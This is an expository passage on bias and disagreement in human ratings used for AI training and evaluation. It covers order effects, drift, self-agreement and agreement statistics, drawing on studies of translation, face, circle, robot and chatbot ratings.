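The most direct measurement comes from machine translation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed scores that online workers had given to Spanish-to-English translations. The workers judged how much of the meaning had survived, on a 100-point slider that started in the middle, and each job contained 100 sentences. Mathur and colleagues z-scored each rater's scores and fitted this regression:

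$$Y_{i,t}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,Y_{i,t-1}+\beta_2\,G_t+\eta$$

$Y_{i,t}$ is the score that rater $i$ gives to item $t$, $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the same rater's previous score, and $\eta$ is noise. $G_t$ is a reference score for the item, here the average over at least 15 good raters. If raters respond only to the item in front of them, $\beta_1$ is zero. Assimilation and anchoring make it positive, while contrast and the gambler's fallacy make it negative.

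Each job included hidden checks, such as deliberately damaged translations and repeated items. For raters who did well on these checks, $\beta_1$ was 0.030, so a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations. For raters whose work the job's organisers had rejected, $\beta_1$ was 0.192. The coefficient on the reference score, which represents the item's quality, was 0.741 for the good raters, about 25 times their $\beta_1$, and 0.256 for the rejected ones, only 1.3 times theirs.

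Among good raters, the carry-over also shrank during the job, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that raters need time to settle on a scale. Fatigue would more likely have increased the carry-over. It did not decline among the rejected raters, perhaps because they never tried to calibrate their ratings.

Yes-or-no tasks gave the opposite sign. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, $\beta_1$ was −0.169 for the more accurate workers. When they judged which of two events happened first, it was −0.567. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of −0.567 means that giving one answer cut the odds of giving it again on the next question by about 43%. Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain this. A developer can't correct every dataset by subtracting the same carry-over if its sign depends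 on the task.

One dataset showed no clear effect. Workers had rated 100 news headlines for six emotions, each from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative they were. No single emotion had a significant carry-over. The pooled ratings had a small negative one (−0.03), but it disappeared among workers whose ratings agreed reasonably well with those of experts. Six other ratings separated consecutive ratings of the same emotion, which may have removed the influence of the earlier one. The sample was also small, with only 1,000 ratings per emotion, so a carry-over as weak as the good translation raters' 0.030 could easily have gone undetected.

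Labels for pictures of faces also tend to move towards earlier labels, though less reliably. In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019) had people rate computer-generated faces on a seven-step scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They were testing for affective priming, a form of assimilation in which a happy face makes the next one look happier. They counted how many happy or unhappy faces in a row had preceded each neutral face, and correlated the count with the label. Across ten random orders, the correlation ranged from −0.19 to 0.33, and the four significant correlations were all positive.

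In a more controlled version, Shen and colleagues showed some people a neutral face after two to four happy faces, and showed others the same neutral face after the same number of unhappy ones. Depending on the length of the run, between 50% and 58% of the neutral faces got a higher average label after happy faces than after unhappy ones, and between 31% and 43% got a lower one. Each face had about ten labels per condition, and no single face showed a significant difference. Some faces consistently got lower labels after happy faces (a contrast effect), so the direction of the effect may depend on the item as well as the task.

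Anchors supplied by the task can have much larger effects. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), the mean rating of a conversational agent's answers was 58.92 without an anchor and 72.94 with one. In a second set-up, the means were 61.25 and 69.02. A scored example answer, placed in the instructions to help raters calibrate, could therefore shift the scores of a whole project. An earlier item in the queue is a weaker anchor, because nobody presents its score as a guide.

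### Why more raters may not help

Mathur and colleagues divided the translations into three groups by the score of the previous sentence. Translations that followed a high-scoring sentence scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. If a rater's scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, the difference is 0.45 points.

The gap of 0.18 is larger than the regression implies. The means of the top and bottom thirds of a normal distribution are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.030 should produce a gap of only 0.07. The regression probably underestimates the effect, because the reference score came from raters who had seen the sentences in the same order, and any bias they shared was counted as quality in $G_t$. The 0.18 figure may be an overestimate, because it is not adjusted for quality. With only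 12 jobs, good translations may have followed other good ones slightly too often by chance.

Averaging over more raters reduced the gap but did not remove it: it was 0.14 with five raters, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with fifteen. To see why, leave aside differences between raters' scales and write the mean score of item $i$ over $R$ raters as

$$\bar s_i=q_i+\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}c_{ri}+\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon_{ri}$$

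where $c_{ri}$ is the order effect on rater $r$'s score. The noise $\varepsilon_{ri}$ differs from rater to rater, so its average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$, to about a quarter of its original size with 15 raters. If everyone sees the items in the same order, however, $c_{ri}$ has a common part that doesn't shrink. Suppose the answer about sleep comes straight after a terrible answer about tax, and contrast adds half a point to its score. The mean will be half a point too high whether three people rate it or three hundred.

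If each rater gets a separate random order, the sleep answer follows a terrible answer for some raters and an excellent one for others. The order effects then raise its score for some raters and lower it for others, and their average moves towards a value that is roughly the same for every item. Mathur and colleagues recommend this, though they had no data with separate orders to test it on. Shuffling the items once and showing every rater the same order still leaves each item's score biased. It does protect the average score of a translation system, because the system's sentences follow good and bad ones about equally often. Mathur and colleagues warn that the bias in individual scores matters when those scores train an automatic metric, and a reward model learns from individual scores in the same way.

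Showing all raters the items in the same order may make the data look more reliable. Shen and colleagues had 49 people label two sets of 40 faces, one in a common order and the other in one of five orders. Agreement, measured by a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.250 with the common order and 0.219 with the different ones. The difference is small, and it was not significant on another measure of disagreement. But it is in the direction expected if raters who see the same order also share the biases it causes, so a developer who picks the design with the highest agreement may be picking the more biased one.

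Giving each rater a separate order turns a shared bias into disagreement between raters. Only averaging can remove that disagreement, so an item with a single rating gains no accuracy. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had people score 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), each in their own random order. One rater said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row they may have begun to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts lower. That would be a contrast effect, but the only evidence for it here is the rater's recollection. Gailit and colleagues think such effects may explain part of the disagreement between their raters, whose scores correlated at only 0.53 to 0.63 in the initial round.

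### Caution at the start of a session

Judges of competitions have to score each performance before they have seen the rest. In figure skating, performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by about 2% on average, according to research that Wang and Pananjady (2022, revised 2023) cite in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*. They propose that a score depends on two things, the item's position $t$ and its rank $r_t$ among the items so far:

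$$y_t=x(t,r_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

Items are ranked from worst to best, so the best of four has rank 4. The function $x$ can be any function that gives a higher score to a higher rank at the same position.

Even without noise, a rater who scores this way will sometimes put items in the wrong order. Four items, numbered from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), are enough to prove this. Suppose one rater sees them in the order 1, 3, 4, 2 and another in the order 4, 1, 2, 3. Neither has anything to compare the first item with, so both give it the same score, $x(1,1)$. In the order 1, 3, 4, 2, the last item has rank 2 and is better than the first, so correct scores require $x(4,2)>x(1,1)$. In the order 4, 1, 2, 3, the last item has rank 3 and is worse than the first, so correct scores require $x(4,3)<x(1,1)$. Both conditions can hold only if rank 3 gets a lower score than rank 2 at the same position, but in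 this model a higher rank never gets a lower score at the same position. At least one of the two raters must therefore make a mistake.

Wang and Pananjady tested the model with circles, whose true order is known. They showed 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and asked which tenth of the set each belonged to. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders, and nobody could change an earlier answer. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got higher ones, though its change was smaller. This fits the prediction that workers score early items cautiously. Workers still scored a large first circle above a small one, so they must have had some expectations beforehand, perhaps from the size of the screen or the shapes in the instructions.

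In another experiment, 50 workers scored circles of sizes 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, in that order. The last circle was larger than the first, but 40 workers failed to score it higher. Half the workers remembered the two sizes the wrong way round. Of the 25 who remembered correctly, 16 still gave scores that contradicted their memory. When the researchers swapped the first and last circles, 49 of another 50 workers got the comparison right.

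How raters used the scale also depended on what they saw first. Five large circles averaged 8.99 out of 10 when they followed five small ones, and 6.78 when they followed a first showing of the same five large circles. Raters again stretched the scale to fit the set, but here the set was only the items they had seen so far.

### An algorithm that undoes the caution

To correct scores, Wang and Pananjady need a specific function, and they choose

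$$x(t,r)=\frac{r}{t+1}$$

The first item always gets 1/2. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. If every order is equally likely, scoring this way gives the smallest expected squared error in predicting each item's final standing. A rater who doesn't know what comes next is therefore sensible to score cautiously, and the caution fades as the rater learns. Under this rule, an item better than 90% of all others scores 0.50 if rated first, and on average about 0.83 if rated tenth and 0.88 if rated fiftieth.

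The algorithm reverses the formula. For each score, it finds the rank $r$ for which $r/(t+1)$ comes closest, and inserts the item at that place in a running list. For the order that misled so many workers, a rater who followed the formula exactly would produce these scores:

| Position | Size of circle | Rank so far | Score | List after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
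| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Sorting by raw score would put circle 2 below circle 1. The algorithm treats the final 0.33 as "second from the bottom of five" and puts the circle in the right place. Wang and Pananjady prove that when the scores contain noise of at most $\delta$ and the true order is random, the expected error of the ranking is at most proportional to $\delta$. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, provided there are enough items and the noise is small.

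Experienced raters' scores need less correction because these raters know roughly what to expect. The algorithm can represent their experience as $n_0$ imaginary earlier items, which changes the formula to $r/(n_0+t+1)$. When $n_0$ is large, the correction barely changes the raw ranking.

The algorithm had mixed results on real scores. Across all 120 orders of the five circles, the raw scores already ranked the circles well, and the algorithm made the ranking worse by over-correcting, especially with a small $n_0$. It beat the raw scores in the experiment with the misleading order, and in the ten-circle experiment when $n_0$ was 5 or 10, but the researchers had designed the orders in both experiments to cause problems. With random orders, the correction can add more error than the order bias does.

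Applying the algorithm to chatbot ratings raises further problems. It returns a ranking, not corrected scores, so its output can't be used directly to train a regression. Choosing $n_0$ is also hard without items whose true order is known. The model doesn't account for anchoring, and it assumes that the rater's view of the true ranking is correct, which is reasonable for circles but not for advice about sleep. Wang and Pananjady recommend the algorithm as an aid, for example to flag cases for a second look. They add that careful correction matters less when raters see very many items from a slowly changing pool. This applies to someone who rates answers full time for months, at least until the developers switch to a better chatbot.

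### Drift and fatigue

Labels can also change steadily over a session. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 44,550 judgements of whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Each of about 900 people labelled a batch of 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to get a hate-speech label, and 4.5 points less likely to get an offensive-language label.

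Beck and colleagues suggest that the order effect arose because people got tired or bored. They tested five question layouts. The effect followed no pattern that contrast or assimilation would explain, and every layout required 100 judgements. But all 15 people who labelled a batch saw it in the same order, so each tweet appeared in only one position. If the random draw put slightly more hateful tweets near the start, the result would look just like fatigue. The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the published standard errors are about the size one gets by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, although many concern the same tweet.

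Longer runs of identical labels are another sign of fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, with a clear trend for two of the three people. Longer runs also make neighbouring labels positively correlated, so in a regression like the one for translations, a tired rater can look like one who assimilates.

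Raters' judgments can also shift between sessions, even when they are steady within each one. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers as annoying or not. One of them called 5.6% of the 2026 passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The passages came in random order, so such a jump affects all kinds of passage about equally, which makes comparisons between kinds more reliable than the absolute rates.

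In RLHF, this kind of drift is still mostly a hypothesis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that changes in a rater's state during the work could systematically distort the labels, and that the distortion could carry over into the trained chatbot. It also offers a framework for testing this.

### The study behind the charge

When Casper and colleagues charged scalar ratings with order bias, the one paper they cited was about games. Yannakakis and Hallam, in *Rating vs. Preference*, compared ratings and pairwise choices in two small studies from 2011. In one of them, 76 children aged 8 to 10 played versions of a physical game called Bug-Smasher for 90 seconds each. They rated how much fun each version was on a 0-to-10 scale in half-point steps and, after every pair, said which of the two had been more fun. The children played pairs in both orders, so a preference for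 a position shows up as an inconsistency. Yannakakis and Hallam measured it with

$$r_o=\frac{K-J}{N}$$

where $K$ counts the cases in which a player favoured whichever game came first, both times, $J$ counts those in which the player favoured whichever came second, both times, and $N$ is the number of cases. A value of 0 means no net order effect, and −1 means that the later game always won.

For ratings, $r_o$ was −0.381 ($p=0.0097$), and for choices it was −0.102 ($p=0.224$). A related reported statistic, $(K+J)/N$, lets us work out how often each game won both times. By rating, the later game did so in 43% of cases and the earlier game in 5%. By choice, the shares were 22% and 12%. The rating shares fit nine cases for the later game and one for the earlier, out of only 21.

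These results are weak evidence for a general claim about ratings. One is significant and the other is not, but by a rough calculation they differ by less than two standard errors. The samples also differ, because Yannakakis and Hallam left out 35 of the 105 pairs of games that the children had rated equally, while the question about choices had no option for a tie. Equal ratings show no order effect, so leaving them out may have inflated the figure for ratings.

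The later game may also have actually been more fun, because the children had learned how to play. A real difference in fun should also affect choices, and the choices did favor the later game, but less strongly than the scores did.

In the other study, 36 adults played the computer game Maze-Ball and rated seven feelings from 1 to 5. Order had a significant effect on four of the seven rating questions and none of the seven choice questions. Players tended to rate the later game as more fun, more relaxing and more boring, and the earlier one as more challenging. Some of this seems to be an effect of practice. Across all seven questions, $r_o$ was −0.090 for ratings and −0.112 for choices, and neither was significant.

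These studies make it plausible that order affects ratings more than choices, but we can't infer from them how large the effect is for chatbots. The players reported their own feelings about a game they had just played, and practice can change those feelings. A rater who reads a chatbot's answer is judging fixed text, although the rater's standard of comparison may change.

### Order effects in ratings of language models

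Newer data on the output of language models suggest smaller effects. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, most of them produced by AI systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. Each screen showed one to four translations of the same document side by side, in shuffled order. Position on the screen made very little difference to the scores. Translations consistently scored lower when a stronger one was on the same screen, but this contrast effect was very small.

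Zouhar and colleagues consider the practical impact negligible, but their procedure left little opportunity for order effects. The instructions described what each range of scores meant, and the translators, unlike the workers who judged circles, could go back and change earlier scores. They also compared neighbouring items on the same screen, so the comparison doesn't show how much carries over from one screen to the next.

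The HelpSteer2 data contain both ratings and choices for the same pairs of chatbot answers, so the two can be compared directly. Wang and colleagues report that the second answer had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. When raters chose between the answers, they preferred the second in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They therefore favoured the second answer by nearly the same margin in both, 5.4 percentage points in ratings and 5.1 in choices. Most of the margin in choices came from pairs in which raters found one answer only slightly better.

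Stronger chatbots may have written more of the second answers, so the cause may not be order. The choices are also not independent of the ratings, because the same people had just scored both answers. Still, if ratings of chatbot answers were much more sensitive to order than choices are, we would expect at least some difference between the two here.

### Order effects in pairwise choices

Comparisons also have an order, because people read one answer before the other. *PARIKSHA* (2024) tested the effect of this order on comparisons of language models' answers in several languages. It repeated 10% of the comparisons with the two answers swapped, and people's choices were consistent more than 90% of the time on average. Some of the remaining changes must be ordinary inconsistency, so position can explain only a small share of the choices. In the human data used in *Automated Concept Discovery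 for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order of the answers was random, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time.

AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, can be far more sensitive to order. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer more than 60% of the time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that four AI judges, when they had to pick a winner, reversed their verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs after the order was swapped.

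An even split between first and second answers doesn't prove that order has no effect on people. Psychologists describe a comparison as a difference between two weighted impressions:

$$d=w_1q_1-w_2q_2$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the qualities of the first and second items, measured from a neutral point, so bad items have negative values. A positive $d$ means that the person prefers the first item. If both items have the same quality $q$, then $d = (w_1-w_2)\,q$. When the first item carries more weight ($w_1 > w_2$), people tend to prefer the first of two equally good items and the second of two equally bad ones. If a set contains both good and bad pairs, these preferences can cancel and leave a 50:50 split overall.

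In experiments where people completed statements of the form "I like apples more than pears", they tended to favour the first item named when both were attractive and the second when both were unattractive. The pattern disappeared when 168 people compared such pairs using arrows that pointed to the preferred item, so that neither item was the subject of a sentence. If the same holds for chatbot answers, "Is answer A better than answer B?" is more likely to bias raters than "Which answer is better?".

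Randomising the order of two answers protects choices in much the same way as separate orders protect ratings. Suppose a rater picks the second answer regardless of its content in one comparison out of ten, and prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y in 80% of the rest. If Y's answer always comes second, X wins only 72% of the comparisons. If the order is random, X wins 77%. The bias then makes the two chatbots look more alike than they are, but it no longer favours either of them.

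## Why raters disagree with themselves and with each other

Even when item order is controlled, two people often give the same answer different scores, and one person often scores it differently on different days. How a developer should handle these differences depends on their cause. A careless click contains no information, a harsh rater's 5 may mean the same as a generous rater's 7, and two raters who want different things from a chatbot can both be right.

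### Where the differences come from

Random noise, the term $\varepsilon$ in the model of the score, comes from slips of the mouse, lapses of attention, or real hesitation between a 6 and a 7. People disagree with themselves because of this noise, order effects and drift. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated from 1 to 5 how similar two chatbot responses were, and rated some pairs again after a long delay. Out of 24 repeats, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. Noise may affect the size of scores more than their order. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the contribution of each section of 50 research papers in two separate rounds. They ranked the sections similarly both times, but varied in how much weight they gave each one.

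Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than others for the same quality, so a severe rater has a low offset $a_r$. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues estimated severity for 11,143 online workers, who answered ten questions about each social media comment in a batch. A severe worker in this study had a high threshold for calling a comment hateful. The estimates had a reliability of 94%, so nearly all the variation in them reflected stable differences between workers rather than chance.

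Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use, which is the term $b_r$. One rater spreads answers from 1 to 10, while another fits the same answers between 6 and 8. Crowding towards the middle is a special case, in which a rater avoids both ends. If $m$ is the middle of the scale, such a rater's scores follow

$$s=m+b_r\,(q-m),\qquad b_r<1$$

With $m=5$ and $b_r=0.5$, an answer of quality 9 scores 7 and an answer of quality 1 scores 3, so the rater looks severe on good answers and lenient on bad ones. If the chatbot rarely gives bad answers, a developer could easily mistake this pattern for general severity.

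The remaining causes concern what the rater is trying to measure. Raters may use different criteria because the instructions leave room for interpretation, like the people who scored a robot's near misses in a card game by different rules. Clearer instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement, but they can't remove differences in values. For example, if a user asks whether to turn down a promotion to care for a sick parent, two raters can understand "helpful" in the same way and still score the chatbot's answer differently because one puts family duty first and the other career.

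### Equal rankings with unequal scores

Suppose two raters score the same four answers from 0 to 10:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Rater B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two raters rank the four answers identically, so they would make the same choice in every pairwise comparison, but they give the same score to only one answer. Their exact agreement is therefore 25%. A third rater who gave 9, 5, 4 and 3 would also have 25% exact agreement with Rater A while ranking the answers in the opposite order, so exact agreement does not show whether raters rank answers the same way.

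The gap $d$ between two raters' scores can be split into parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2=\bar d^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

The average squared gap in the example is $(0+1+4+9)/4=3.5$. Rater B scores 1.5 points lower on average, so severity accounts for $1.5^2=2.25$. The remaining 1.25 comes from Rater B's narrower range. In real data, this remainder would also include noise and differences in criteria and values.

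These gaps matter most when each answer has only one rater. If Rater A scores answer 3 and Rater B scores answer 4, the better answer gets a 6 and the worse one a 7.

### What the measures of agreement answer

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within items with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two scores of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two scores picked at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It doesn't require every rater to score every item, which makes it practical for large projects.

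The value of alpha depends on how one counts disagreement. One can treat the scores as unordered labels, so that a 3 and a 4 disagree as much as a 3 and a 9. One can also use only their order or square the numerical gap between them. With squared gaps, $D_o$ in the example is 3.5 and $D_e$ is 8.43, so alpha is 0.58.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items themselves:

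$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{absolute}}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance between items, $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance in severity between raters, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. The absolute version counts severity as error and the consistency version leaves it out, so a developer who pools raw scores from different people needs the absolute version.

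| Measure | Question | Raters A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often do they give the same number? | 25% |
| Correlation | Do their scores rise and fall together? | 1.00 |
| Alpha, unordered labels | Do they match more often than chance? | 0.19 |
| Alpha, order only | Do they place items at similar ranks within the pooled scores? | 0.73 |
| Alpha, squared gaps | Are their numbers closer than chance? | 0.58 |
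| ICC, consistency | Do they agree once severity is set aside? | 0.80 |
| ICC, absolute | Can one rater's number stand in for the other's? | 0.66 |

A report of "high agreement" means little unless it names the measure, because different measures can give different values for the same ratings. In *RAVEL* (2026), two experts scored each piece of writing by a language model. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71.

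The ICC also depends on how many raters one averages. For a single rating with reliability $\rho$, the mean of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found an ICC of only 0.49 to 0.55 for single human ratings, while the averaged ratings were acceptably reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five raters' scores would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.83. A paper can properly report the higher figure, but it does not measure the reliability of individual scores, which are all that a dataset with one rating per answer contains.

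The choice of items also affects the intraclass correlation (ICC). If the variance in quality is 9 and the error variance is 1, the ICC is 0.90. If the chatbot then improves until most of its answers are similar in quality, and the variance in quality falls to 1, the ICC drops to 0.50, although the raters are as precise as before.

### One hundred robot clips, shown twice

The most detailed comparison of self-agreement on coarse and fine scales comes from robotics. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, recruited 90 crowdworkers to judge a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half gave binary feedback (good or bad), and the other half chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

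Each participant watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one movement. The clips came from six attempts at the task, three successful and three failed, by a robot that had only partly learned it. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but nobody told the participants. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

Binary raters gave the same answer to a repeated clip 76.3% of the time on average. Raters using the 0-to-10 scale gave the same number only 25.2% of the time. Their second score was within one point of the first in 58.2% of cases and within two points in 77.7%. The difference from binary feedback was significant when counting exact matches or scores within one point, but not when counting scores within two points ($p=0.775$).

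Many raters also gave higher or lower ratings overall in one session than in the other. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant for 27 of the 45 scalar raters and 15 of the 45 binary raters. Yu and colleagues separately counted a rater as biased if their average moved by more than 0.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale, or if their share of "good" answers moved by more than 0.05. By this standard, 41 scalar raters and 33 binary raters shifted, more of them upwards than downwards.

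The binary count probably includes considerable noise. With self-agreement of 76.3%, about 24 of a rater's 100 answers changed. If changes were equally likely in either direction, the share of "good" answers would typically move by about 0.05 by chance, so roughly a quarter of raters whose standard stayed the same would count as biased. The comparison of 27 with 15 is also less clear than it looks, because a statistical test can detect the same change of standard more easily in graded scores than in yes-or-no answers.

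Raters also differed from each other. On average, a binary rater's feedback differed significantly from that of 58.1% of the others in the group, and a scalar rater's from that of 84.4%. But the test compared the overall distribution of two people's scores, not their scores for each clip. It could find a significant difference between Raters A and B in the earlier example despite their identical rankings, and it could find none between two people with opposite opinions if one used each score as often as the other did. The 84.4% is therefore evidence that raters differed in severity and range, but it doesn't measure how often they disagreed about which movements were good.

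Other results favoured the scalar group. Scalar raters took 29 minutes and 56 seconds on average, only 34 seconds longer than binary raters, which counts against the claim that scoring takes noticeably more effort than a simple verdict. Yu and colleagues also measured how well each group's feedback correlated with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate, including the advantage that COACH uses, and found no significant difference. They then developed an algorithm, STEADY, to clean up the scalar scores before training.

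Both sessions showed the clips in the same order, which may have inflated the self-agreement figures. If a bad movement made the next one look better, it did so both times, making the raters seem more consistent. The study also lasted only about half an hour and repeated each clip once, so it can't show how much people's standards change over weeks of work.

### How much of the self-agreement is chance?

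Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference in self-agreement disappears if small mismatches count as agreement. But a wider tolerance also makes accidental agreement more likely, so a fair comparison measures self-agreement against the rate expected by chance.

If people used every answer equally often and their second answer were independent of the first, binary raters would agree with themselves 50% of the time. On the 11-point scale, 49 of the 121 possible pairs of scores are within two points of each other (11 are equal, 20 differ by one point and 18 by two), so chance agreement within two points would be about 40%.

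| Feedback | Observed self-agreement | Chance | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.3% | 50.0% | 53% |
| 0 to 10, exact | 25.2% | 9.1% | 18% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 44% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 63% |

The last column is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance. On this assumption, Yu and colleagues' conclusion holds. Relative to chance, agreement within two points among scalar raters was slightly higher than agreement among binary raters.

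Raters may not use all the available values evenly, though, and uneven use raises chance agreement. Suppose a scalar rater chose at random among only the numbers from 5 to 9, each equally often. Self-agreement would be 20% for exact matches, 52% within one point and 76% within two, which is close to what the study found. A binary rater who pressed "good" at random 86% of the time would also reach 76%. The averages alone therefore don't rule out chance as the source of most of the agreement in either group. Yu and colleagues report that most participants gave a balanced mix of feedback and some preferred high values, which makes such an extreme case unlikely for the group as a whole. A proper correction for chance agreement would use each person's own distribution of answers.

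Tolerance also makes the scale coarser. If two scores must differ by at least three points for the difference to count, an 11-point scale has only about four usable levels, such as 0, 3, 6 and 9. That is still finer than good or bad, and it is consistent with the handful of levels that listeners could tell apart in the tone experiments. But it doesn't justify treating single points as precise measurements, as the squared-error loss does.

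### Why a shared scale does not make scores comparable

Raters who use the same 0-to-10 scale can still mean different things by the same number. Economists face a stricter version of this problem when they average different people's utilities, because each person's utilities can be shifted or stretched without changing that person's preferences. Boutilier (2003) showed that decisions based on such averages are sensitive to which of these equivalent versions is used for each person.

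Suppose two raters score chatbots X and Y from 0 to 10. One uses the whole scale and gives X an 8 and Y a 5. The other only gives scores between 5 and 7, and gives X a 6 and Y a 7. X wins with an average of 7 to Y's 6. If we stretch the second rater's range over the whole scale, that rater's scores become 5 for X and 10 for Y. Y then wins with an average of 7.5 to X's 6.5, even though neither rater's opinion has changed.

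Boutilier gave a condition, called extremum equivalence, under which averaging does make sense, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply it to ratings of text. All raters must agree on which outcome is best, which is worst, and the number each of the two should get. Together with a standard assumption about how people value gambles, this makes the average meaningful, because the two endpoints put all raters on a common scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the scale of a thermometer.

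In machine translation, raters may come close to sharing the same endpoints for a scale, because a developer can show all of them a correct translation and a wrong one. Open-ended writing has no such shared endpoints. For a question about sleep, one rater's ideal answer is three short tips and another's is a detailed plan with reasons for each step. Their worst answers may differ too, since one rater may be thinking of useless advice and the other of a dangerous dose of sleeping pills. A label such as HelpSteer2's "perfectly helpful" marks the end of the scale but doesn't specify which answer belongs there.

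Ethayarajh and Jurafsky illustrate the problem with one person who scores between 0 and 10 and another who scores between 90 and 100. This difference distorts comparisons when the two people rate different chatbots, but not when both rate every chatbot, because each chatbot's average then includes both offsets. Differences in how widely people spread their scores distort comparisons in both cases, because the person with the wider spread has more influence on the average.

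The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so ratings that fail it can still rank chatbots correctly. If most raters prefer X to Y by a clear margin, no reasonable rescaling of their scores will make Y win. The condition also involves a judgement about fairness. The second rater above may use a narrow range out of habit, or may care less about the difference between X and Y. Giving everyone the same endpoints treats the narrow range as a habit, and you can't tell from the scores alone whether that is right.

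### When raters agree closely

Some projects do get human raters to agree closely on scalar scores. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (2024), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme had online workers use a slider to judge how well a source supported a claim from Wikipedia. They report high agreement, with no more raters per item than the original three-category version of the task needed. ("Calibration" in the title refers to a model's probabilities.)

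The slider also captured differences that the categories missed. In a second task, workers judged whether an indirect reply meant yes or no. "Should be!", in answer to "Are you in on Monday?", scored 0.9. "We have some crossover", in answer to a question about sharing one's parents' taste in music, scored 0.6. The original dataset had labelled both "probably yes".

This is good evidence that people can use a fine scale sensibly, but the conditions were favourable. Jiang and colleagues admitted only workers whose scores on five test claims correlated above 0.6 with the average of the other workers, so people who disagreed with the rest were excluded before the project began. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in how harshly workers score or how much of the scale they use. In the second task, the screen showed workers the closest lower and higher scores they had already given, so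 they could place each new item between two earlier ones. The scale also had clear endpoints, since "certainly true" and "certainly false" mean nearly the same thing to everyone, while ratings of helpfulness have no such endpoints. Jiang and colleagues note that people's rankings can be consistent when their scores are not, and suggest that rankings may be more reliable where precise scores are hard to give.

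Trained essay raters can be almost equally strict on average and still disagree about individual essays, the reverse of Raters A and B. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that the two human raters of each set of essays in a public collection differed in their average score by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the AI judges in the same audit differed by 15% to 33%. Yet the correlation between the human raters' scores was only 0.62 to 0.77.

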